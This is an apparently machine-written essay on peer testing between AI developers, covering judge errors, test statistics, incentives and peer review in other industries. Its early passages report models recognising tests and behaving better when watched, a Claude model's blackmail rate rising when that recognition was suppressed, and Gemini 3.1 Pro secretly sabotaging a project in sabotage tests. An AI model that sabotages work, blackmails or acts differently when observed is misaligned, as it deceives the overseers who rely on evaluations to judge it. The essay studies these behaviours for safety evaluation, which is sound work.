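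In the first of these conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11.1% of the time. The researchers had chosen conversations about subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views, so this doesn't make GPT-5.5 the better judge in general. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then failed to return a valid label in about three quarters of attempts, mostly because it declined to choose. Two companies testing each other could reduce the problem by not telling the judge how they will use the scores, and by having a model from each company mark the same conversations. A person should read the transcript when the judges disagree.

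Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. During OpenAI's scheming tests, the reasoning of both Opus 4 and o3 included statements to this effect. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a low rate of bad behaviour could be misleading. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. An outside tester could not have suppressed those signs through an ordinary API.

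Counting only the conversations in which a model mentions a test does not solve the problem. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to conclude much from. It may also have recognised the test in some of the other 8 without mentioning it.

### What a second tester adds

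These problems make rankings unreliable, but a company that wants to fix its model needs a list of faults more than a ranking. For that purpose, the value of a rival's tests depends on how many faults they find that the company missed.

Suppose that a developer's own tests catch 60% of a model's serious faults and a rival's tests catch 50%. (These percentages, and the others in the calculations below, are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.) If the two companies' chances of finding a fault are independent, the rival catches half of the 40% that the developer missed. Together they find 80%:

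1 − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.80

But companies that hire from the same universities and read the same papers will often look in the same places. If the rival catches only 20% of what the developer missed, the total is 68%:

0.60 + (0.40 × 0.20) = 0.68

The rival's tests need not be any weaker in this case. They could still catch half of all the faults if they found 70% of those the developer already knew about. A rival with a long list of findings may therefore be less useful than one with a short list of unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's statement that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own priorities suggests a good deal of overlap, if we take it at face value. To measure the overlap properly, each company would have to list the faults it already knew about before seeing the other's results.

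Tests that are unfamiliar to a model may be especially valuable. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes a developer that keeps training a model until it passes most of the developer's own tests and then releases it. The released model will pass most of them whether it is safe, has only learned to handle those particular cases, or recognises the tests and hides its faults. The developer's tests will therefore catch few of the faults that remain. A rival's tests could catch more if the developer has not trained the model on them. They will gradually lose this advantage if the rival publishes them or runs the same ones every year.

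The benefit of testing a rival's models also has to justify the work. OpenAI found Anthropic's models fairly straightforward to test, though it wanted more standard tools. Anthropic emphasised the logistical effort and the difficulty of using unfamiliar models, and expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing. It thought publishing tests for anyone to run would often be more practical.

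### What a clean result proves

A tester that finds nothing wrong has shown that a fault is fairly rare in conversations like those it tested. Suppose that Anthropic's judge had found no case of some dangerous behaviour in all 1,250 conversations. If the behaviour occurs at a true rate *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing none is:

(1 − *p*)^1250

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.24%. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of conversations.)

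However, the conversations probably weren't independent, because they came from only 250 seed prompts, an average of five conversations per seed. If the seed completely determined whether the model misbehaved, the tester would effectively have had only 250 trials, and the limit would rise to about 1.2%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians describe how similar the results within a group are by a correlation, *r*, which runs here from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With five conversations per seed, the number of independent trials is roughly:

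1250 ÷ (1 + 4*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the conversations give as much information as about 417 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.7%. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more by writing more seeds than by running each one more often. Repeating a seed still helps to show how reliably a particular fault recurs.

Even at the lowest of these limits, 0.24%, a million similar conversations would include 2,400 harmful cases, and at 1.2% they would include 12,000. The limits also assume that the judge notices every case. If it misses one in five, the true rate could be a quarter higher, which would raise the lowest limit to 0.3%.

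These calculations can't be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave with real customers. Anthropic deliberately chose difficult situations, so a fault might be much rarer in ordinary use. It could also be more common if customers do something that none of the 250 seeds covered. Anthropic described the set as fairly arbitrary and warned that the absolute scores were not meaningful.

### How many of the findings are real

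A test can also report faults that aren't real, and these false alarms are a particular problem when real faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 suspected faults, of which 10 are real. If its test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of real faults, it will correctly report eight. If it also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 90, it will wrongly report nine. The rival then receives 17 reports, more than half of which are false.

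A smaller share of reports is correct when faults are rarer, and the most dangerous faults may well be among the rarest. If only one of the 100 were real, the same test would produce on average 0.8 true reports and 9.9 false ones, so about one report in thirteen would be correct.

A second check helps a great deal. If the reviewer puts the 17 reports through another test that is just as accurate but whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, about six true reports and one false one will remain. The check will also throw out one or two real faults. Running the same grader again would probably repeat its mistakes, such as failing Opus 4's advice to the landlord. OpenAI discovered that error because people read the answers.

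The reviewed company can provide another check, because it knows how its model is supposed to work. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could quickly recognise a failure caused by Anthropic's text-only tools. The reviewer should send the full transcript, the system prompt, the model's settings and the number of attempts it took to produce the fault, so that the company can repeat the test with its own tools. If the fault does not reappear, the model may still have it, because a fault that occurs in 5% of runs will fail to appear in 20 attempts more than a third of the time.

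A reviewer can be less certain of a fault before reporting it if the fault could do serious harm. Even a one-in-thirteen chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is worth a few days of an engineer's time. For a tendency to flatter, it makes more sense to confirm the finding before reporting it.

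## What gives a company reason to act on a rival's criticism

When a rival reports a real fault, the company that built the model still has to decide whether to fix it. The fix takes engineers away from other work, and may delay a release or make the model refuse harmless requests more often. A rival cannot order the company to make the fix, so criticism changes what a company does only if the company has its own reason to act.

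### Five routes from criticism to change

Companies need the least pressure to act when they learn something new from a rival's criticism. A company that did not know about a fault and can fix it cheaply will normally fix it, since a better model is easier to sell. Both conditions matter, because a company that has known about a fault for months and considers the fix too expensive learns from a rival's report only that someone else has noticed it. OpenAI seems to have learned fairly little about its own models from Anthropic's findings in 2025, since they generally matched its existing priorities.

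Concern for its reputation can lead a company to act on a rival's criticism, but only if customers, staff or officials hear about the fault and care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model for themselves. They therefore cannot easily avoid a dangerous model or pay less for it. A rival has the skill to assess the model and warn them, although they may discount what a competitor says.

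Investors may also give a company reason to act. "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for," the analyst Carolina Milanesi said of Anthropic in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. But Anthropic sells itself on safety, and a developer that has never done so has less to lose from a rival's criticism. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. That race faces the same difficulty, because companies will join it only if somebody rewards them for it.

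Employees may pay the most attention to a rival's criticism. In a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). In September, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An Anthropic researcher had already resigned with a warning about the technology. The resignation may have contributed, but Amodei's essay gives the recent speed of AI progress as a reason for changing course.

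Reciprocity works when the reviewer expects to be reviewed. If OpenAI dismisses Anthropic's findings, Anthropic can dismiss OpenAI's next time, or stop testing. Both companies must also expect further rounds and want each other's reviews. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence, from a simplified game, of how people behave in such a situation. Participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not executives, but the result suggests that a company struggling to catch up may be the hardest to hold to a mutual arrangement.

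Companies have shared exposure when one company's accident harms the others, for example by frightening customers away from all AI models or prompting strict new laws. This gives the reviewer a reason to report a dangerous fault even if nobody will do the same for it. It gives the reviewed company less reason to act, because that company already bears its own share of the loss and can ignore the rest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience for profit, harm to others, and the prize for beating a rival. A company that took all the harm to others into account would still have the other two incentives.

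Under a conditional promise, a company agrees to make a burdensome change if its rivals do the same. This helps when the main drawback of a fix is that competitors will get ahead. Each company must be able to check whether the others have kept their word and have some way to respond if they have not.

A company may take less demanding steps without such a promise. In September 2026 Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The proposals for a slower pace depended on the companies acting together, and to some extent on regulation.

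### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these incentives combine. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and only their relative sizes matter.

A rival privately tells a company about a fault that would cost 10 to fix. If the company leaves the fault alone, it has a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it 100. The expected loss is 5, which is less than the cost of the fix, so a company that cares only about profit will ignore the finding.

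Now suppose that the rival will publish the finding after 90 days if the fault is still there, and that the bad publicity would cost the company 8. Ignoring the finding now costs 13, so the company fixes the fault. In general, it does so when:

(*p* × *L*) + *R* > *F*

Here *p* is the probability of an accident, *L* the company's loss if one happens, *R* the damage to its reputation from ignoring the fault, and *F* the cost of the fix.

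The deadline works only because fixing the fault prevents the bad publicity. If the rival's report did the same damage either way, the company would lose 18 by fixing the fault and 13 by ignoring it, so it would go back to ignoring it. A reviewer that wants repairs should therefore give clear credit for them.

The company also has to decide whether to take part. Suppose the rival's findings are worth 6 to the company, after allowing for any fixes it would have to make, but a record of written warnings adds 9 to its expected legal liability. It would lose 3 by joining, so it stays out. If legal protection cut the added liability to 3, the company would gain 3 by joining, so it would take part.

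But the same protection could remove the company's reason to fix the fault. If it also limits what victims can recover, so that an accident costs the company 40 instead of 100, the expected loss falls to 2. Adding the reputational damage of 8 brings the cost of ignoring the fault to 10, the same as the cost of fixing it.

| Situation | Cost of fixing | Cost of ignoring | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
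| The finding stays private | 10 | 5 | Ignores it |
| The rival will publish after 90 days | 10 | 5 + 8 = 13 | Fixes it |
| The rival will publish, but the law limits the company's loss to 40 | 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 | Has nothing to gain by fixing it |

Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting the company when it takes part while leaving it fully liable for accidents. For example, they could bar a victim's lawyers from treating participation as an admission of fault, without changing the amount of damages. The company would then take part and still face a cost of 13 if it ignored the finding.

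This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. If the accident would cost the public another 900, the total expected harm is 50, so the fix is easily worth its cost of 10. But the company counts only 5 of that harm. Askell and colleagues add that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters.

### Whether rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how competition can weaken safety even when every company would prefer more of it. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, and the others make similar cuts to catch up. All the companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

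AI companies face a collective action problem over safety. All of them would be better off if they all kept up an acceptable level of safety work, but each expects to gain by doing less. They can cooperate on this and still compete in everything else.

Whether a company cooperates depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose it gets 10 if both companies are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, the careful company gets 0 and the other gets 8. With a probability *p* that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when:

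10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

The company therefore needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. If being the only careful company were worth 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only a little more than half sure. But if cutting corners against a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 8, even complete trust in the rival would not be reason enough to be careful. Liability, regulation or the loss of customers would first have to make cutting corners less profitable.

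Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the others will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss if everybody cuts corners. Peer challenge can help with trust, because each company learns more about what the other does. Publication can also make cheating less profitable.

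Cooperation should be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since each can respond to how the other behaved last time. Askell and colleagues attribute the absence of a similar race in more established industries, such as pharmaceuticals, mainly to laws and market pressures that penalize companies for unsafe products.

Their argument shows that cooperation is possible, but not that AI companies have the payoffs it needs. It also divides conduct neatly into cooperation and defection, whereas a company could do too little safety work without realising it. (That last case is the one in which a rival's criticism could help simply by pointing it out.)

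### How sharing can backfire

More information can also make rivals behave worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

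The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

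In a race between two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is half that capability. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, wins, and runs a 25% risk of disaster.

Learning a rival's capability is dangerous when the two teams turn out to be close. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader knows that its rival could score 1.3 by dropping all precautions. To stay level, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If the rival's capability were only 0.3, the leader could take every precaution and still win, so knowing this would make it safer.

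The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, sharing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more the teams know is therefore too sweeping. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the text. They also warn that secrecy can stop teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

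The dangerous information in this model is about capability, and some peer challenge reveals little of it. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that GPT-4.1 is too willing to help criminals, neither company learns much about who is ahead. Testing an unreleased AI model would reveal much more. Rivals could reduce the danger by sharing information about faults and safeguards but not launch dates or general capability scores.

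The model also leaves out most of what might restrain a company. It has one race with one winner, no customers, no courts, and no later rounds in which a rival could respond.

### What later models change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model, so that the team with the higher score does not always win. The paper is about states competing over military technology, including advanced AI. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, and the race is less dangerous if teams know each other's capabilities than if they keep them secret.

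In one of their examples, secrecy becomes the safer choice only when a lead of 0.5 in the score wins about 95% of the time. A lead in commercial AI seems less decisive than that now, since several developers with models of different strength have paying customers. It could become more decisive if AI speeds up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the size of his arsenal, and the United States, which could not check, built missiles quickly because it thought it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how such a race can happen, but it does little to test their model because they chose it as an illustration.

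They also found that teams can be less cautious when both teams' precautions affect the risk of disaster, instead of only the winner's. Each team then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If both teams' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, their formula gives a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count (unless safety was already at its maximum). Companies that share a danger may therefore leave the work of reducing it to one another.

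A conditional promise can sometimes give a company reason to act on a rival's criticism. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain between great powers, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side does better by keeping the pact, so it needs no outside enforcement. AI companies might similarly offer safeguards to a weaker rival that agreed to use them before releasing a dangerous model. But when the rewards of leading are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far behind the weaker side is.

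Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a steady speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company's capability is ahead of safety, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. In the full model, the risk can rise as capability gets further ahead, but the constant version is easier to follow. Each company's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β.

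Each company could promise to advance no faster than safety as long as the other does the same, and to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. With a disaster rate of λ, this promise can hold only if:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the companies would get by racing together instead of moving only as fast as safety research. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the disaster rate must be at least 0.5. Below that, racing is worth the risk to both companies, whatever the harm to the public.

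Racing can also sustain itself as long as λ is no higher than (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in this example, so both outcomes are possible when λ is between 0.5 and 1. Both companies would prefer to slow down together, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races. A company that declined to go first could still be sincere in calling for a joint slowdown.

A rival's tests could matter here if they persuaded both companies that the danger was greater than they had thought. The tests could also help enforce the promise. Fudenberg and Koh show that a company can break it secretly if its rival sees only released models. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead the company can build, and the harder the promise is to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could let the rival find out sooner by reporting on internal progress.

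Information about capability often raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but it lowers the danger here because a company can respond when its rival speeds up. Today's developers release model after model and watch one another closely, so a repeated contest seems to describe them better. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round, leaving little time to respond to a broken promise.

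### Whether safer methods let everyone go faster

Even criticism that leads to a fix might not make the world safer. A company with better safeguards may release stronger models, or release them sooner, and cancel out the gain in safety, just as drivers with better brakes could drive faster.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this objection some support. If shared research raises the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.75, companies that keep pace with safety will use the whole improvement to develop their models 50% faster, and the risk will stay at zero.

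If the companies race instead, they are already going as fast as they can, and better safety research slows the growth of the danger. Such research also makes the promise easier to keep, because the lowest disaster rate at which it can hold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a rate of 0.4 is now high enough. But when the danger grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, the companies may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they do.

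Sharing a safety method could create a different problem if the method also makes a model more useful, as many do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states, and in it a country that is behind sometimes avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. If companies behave similarly, sharing such a method could help a weaker developer catch up and take the risk sooner. A safeguard that only blocks dangerous requests would do little to help a company catch up.

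The objection is strongest when companies misjudge how much safer they have become. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know exactly how far safety research has advanced, but real developers do not. Suppose each release carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and a company believes a new safeguard has cut this to 0.5%. It decides to make four releases instead of one, expecting the same total risk. If the true figure is 1%, the total risk is about 4%, roughly double what the company expects. A rival that tried to break the safeguard before the extra releases might discover the mistake.

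## What peer review achieved in nuclear power, chemicals and local government

AI developers have little experience of reviewing one another, but other organisations have done it for decades. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, and English councils send senior staff and politicians to examine other councils. Chemical companies tried a weaker system, a shared code with gentle pressure on those who fell behind. Researchers have measured effects against a proper comparison group only for the chemical industry's system.

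### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident turned the public against every reactor, however well its owner ran it. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their reactors. *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees (1994), is a book about the institute.

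About every two years, a team from INPO spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some of its members work for other operators and return to their own plants afterwards. The team watches the control room staff, asks questions and looks at how the plant maintains its equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The ratings are not public, but the chief executives see them at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know how poorly it is run. A poor rating can also raise the operator's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account.

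The companies that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews also govern it. INPO's president reports to a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar board.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was an early test of the system. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 1985 a government inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge the plant with a violation. The NRC did not order the plant to shut down until March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president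 then wrote to the operating company's board condemning the company's management, and the company's president and chief executive both left within months.

INPO had recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but the company did not fix the problems while the criticism stayed private. INPO had far more influence once the regulator had closed the plant and it was losing money every day.

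*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But Rees also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case inspected the plant and shut it down. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC sometimes did not issue a safety notice if INPO had already warned the industry.

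Nobody has been able to measure reliably how much safer INPO made the plants. They had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the years after its founding, but regulation became stricter over the same period, and operators also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at the same time. Rees's favourable verdict therefore rests on a judgement of how INPO worked.

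Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a member when a tsunami disabled the plant in March 2011. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how well staff operated a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive a wave higher than the builders had assumed. After the accident, WANO's members agreed that reviews would also cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of plant design, and that each plant would be reviewed every four years instead of every six.

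A more thorough review might still have changed little in Japan. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the regulators had colluded with the company, so WANO could not have counted on them to act on a warning.

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members, eventually about 180 companies, to take part.

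Members adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a company should organise but not how much pollution it should cut. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

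King and Lenox tested whether the glove was enough. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which publishes them, and the study used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it on the difference:

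relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than others of its kind, so a company did not score badly merely because it owned large plants or made something that is dirty to produce.

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members sped up while members improved no faster than before. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did harm.

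Companies chose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a clever way round this, using the other plants that a company owned. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Yet the pressure in New Jersey does nothing directly about pollution in Louisiana. Membership that comes about in this way is a fairer test of what the programme does. (The method would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, but statistical checks gave no sign of a problem.)

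Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised some of the output figures that King and Lenox had used, because a plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Using better data, from 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that the programme had no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. With more plants, they later estimated an increase of about 15%.

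Membership does appear to have reduced accidents, although two methods gave very different estimates of how much. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, found only 0.66 fewer, or about 15% if we assume the same starting rate. The first method also produced a larger fall, of 5.75 per 100 plants, for accidents connected with process safety or breaches of the codes. These are only some of the accidents, and their number should not normally fall by more than the total, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

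One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use their peers' advice on preventing explosions.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. This benefited the members, but King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. In 2002 a communications manager at one member, Georgia-Pacific, said the company believed in the programme's goals but could not give specifics about its own compliance, according to the Duke Chronicle's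 *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*.

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would help, and from 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, drew on 1,460 plants and reached the same conclusion.

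The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, they check whether a company's management system meets the specification's requirements. A company can meet these requirements for planning, recording and reviewing its work and still pollute as much as before. The studies also don't show what would have happened if failing an audit had carried a serious penalty.

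The industry has still kept the model. In February 2026 Canada's chemical association agreed to adopt the American certification scheme (Chemical Processing, *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications*, 2026). The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme caused the fall.

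### Local government

The phrase "peer challenge" comes from English local government. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, launched its corporate peer challenge in September 2011, while the government was abolishing the national body that had inspected them.

A council starts by writing an account of its own position, and the LGA briefs the review team on the council's finances. The team of senior officers and politicians from other councils then spends up to four days on site. In Kensington and Chelsea in July 2025, it met more than 75 people, according to Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Local Government Association Corporate Peer Challenge*. Every review covers the council's priorities, leadership, finances, governance and capacity, and the council can add a problem it wants the team to examine.

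The team presents its findings before it leaves. The council may correct factual errors in the written report but must publish it within three months, and an action plan within five, according to the Local Government Association's *Corporate Peer Challenge*. Some of the team return after about ten months to review what the council has done, and the council must publish that review too.

The Local Government Association's annual report for 2025/26, *Corporate, finance and governance peer challenge programme*, found that every leader and chief executive who answered the survey was satisfied with peer challenge, and that councils had made progress on 94% of the actions in their plans. But a first meeting can count as progress, and the councils had written the plans themselves.

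*Rising to the Challenge* (Downe, Bottrill and Martin, 2017) is a more thorough evaluation than the survey. The LGA commissioned it, but the researchers worked at Cardiff University. They studied 12 councils, interviewed reviewers and followed one review for four days, and they found real changes. One council saved £760,000 after reviewers questioned how much it was setting aside to repay debt. Oxford reduced its heads of service from twelve to seven and appointed an assistant chief executive. It might have done so anyway, but more slowly, because its managers had been discussing a change for some time without making one.

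Downe and colleagues could not measure the effect of the reviews on a council's overall performance, because budget cuts, elections and changes in the local economy were also affecting it. They also noticed a problem with asking councils what they had learned. Several said the reviewers had told them little they did not already know, but chief executives may be reluctant to say they were surprised, because that would mean admitting they had missed something.

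The most useful criticism often didn't reach the public. Chief executives described blunt private conversations at the end of each day, followed by a written report that one of them called "sanitised". Councils had a say in who led the review team, and one chief executive admitted it was tempting to pick a friend who would go easy. Other councils avoided review altogether, apparently for fear of being "found out", and some politicians who reviewed other councils had never volunteered their own.

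The LGA was slow to press councils that had not had a review. In 2017 it rejected a call to name them, according to the trade magazine The MJ. Three years later, a small minority had still not had one (Peters, 2020, *'Small minority' of councils have still not had a corporate peer challenge*). The rules have since become stricter. Councils have had to publish their reports since July 2022, and the UK government now expects every council to have a review at least once every five years, according to its *Best value standards and intervention*.

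The Cardiff study of 12 councils used Thurrock, east of London, as an example of how a review can provide reassurance. The visiting team had noted better services and culture, and strong local growth. Jones (2022), who led the later government inspection, reports that the council borrowed huge sums between 2016 and 2022, mostly from other councils, and put them into investments whose risks it failed to understand or control. It ended up more than £1 billion in debt. The inspectors found that, by then, "external criticism and challenge have been routinely dismissed" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer, *"Dereliction in leadership" and inadequate governance behind financial collapse at Thurrock*).

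The LGA's director of improvement told The MJ that nobody could expect a peer challenge to have spotted Thurrock's investments. He has a point, since a four-day visit is not an audit and much of the borrowing may have come afterwards. But every review had to cover financial viability, and this one reassured a council that wanted reassurance. The inspectors who uncovered the failure were also peers, from neighbouring Essex County Council, but the government had sent them, so Thurrock could not choose or refuse them.

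### Which features go with improvement

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | English councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About two weeks inside the plant | None for rivals; outside auditors from 2005 | Up to four days inside the council |
| Confidentiality | Ratings go to chief executives, not the public | Self-assessments go to the association | Published report, franker private talks |
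| Follow-up | Another inspection about two years later | Annual self-assessment, later audits | Published action plan; return visit after about ten months |
| Sanction | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Bad publicity |
| Outside regulator | Inspects plants itself and can close them | Regulates pollution but does not enforce the codes | Government can send inspectors and commissioners |
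| Effect | Probably large, but no comparison group | No gain on pollution; probably fewer accidents | Useful changes in individual councils; overall effect unknown |

Three cases cannot show which of these features matters most, because the features occur together. INPO had better access than Responsible Care, but it also had fewer members, a stronger regulator and a common insurer. The certification studies come closest to isolating a single feature, and they suggest that adding an outside auditor is not enough if the auditor looks at management systems and poor performers face few consequences.

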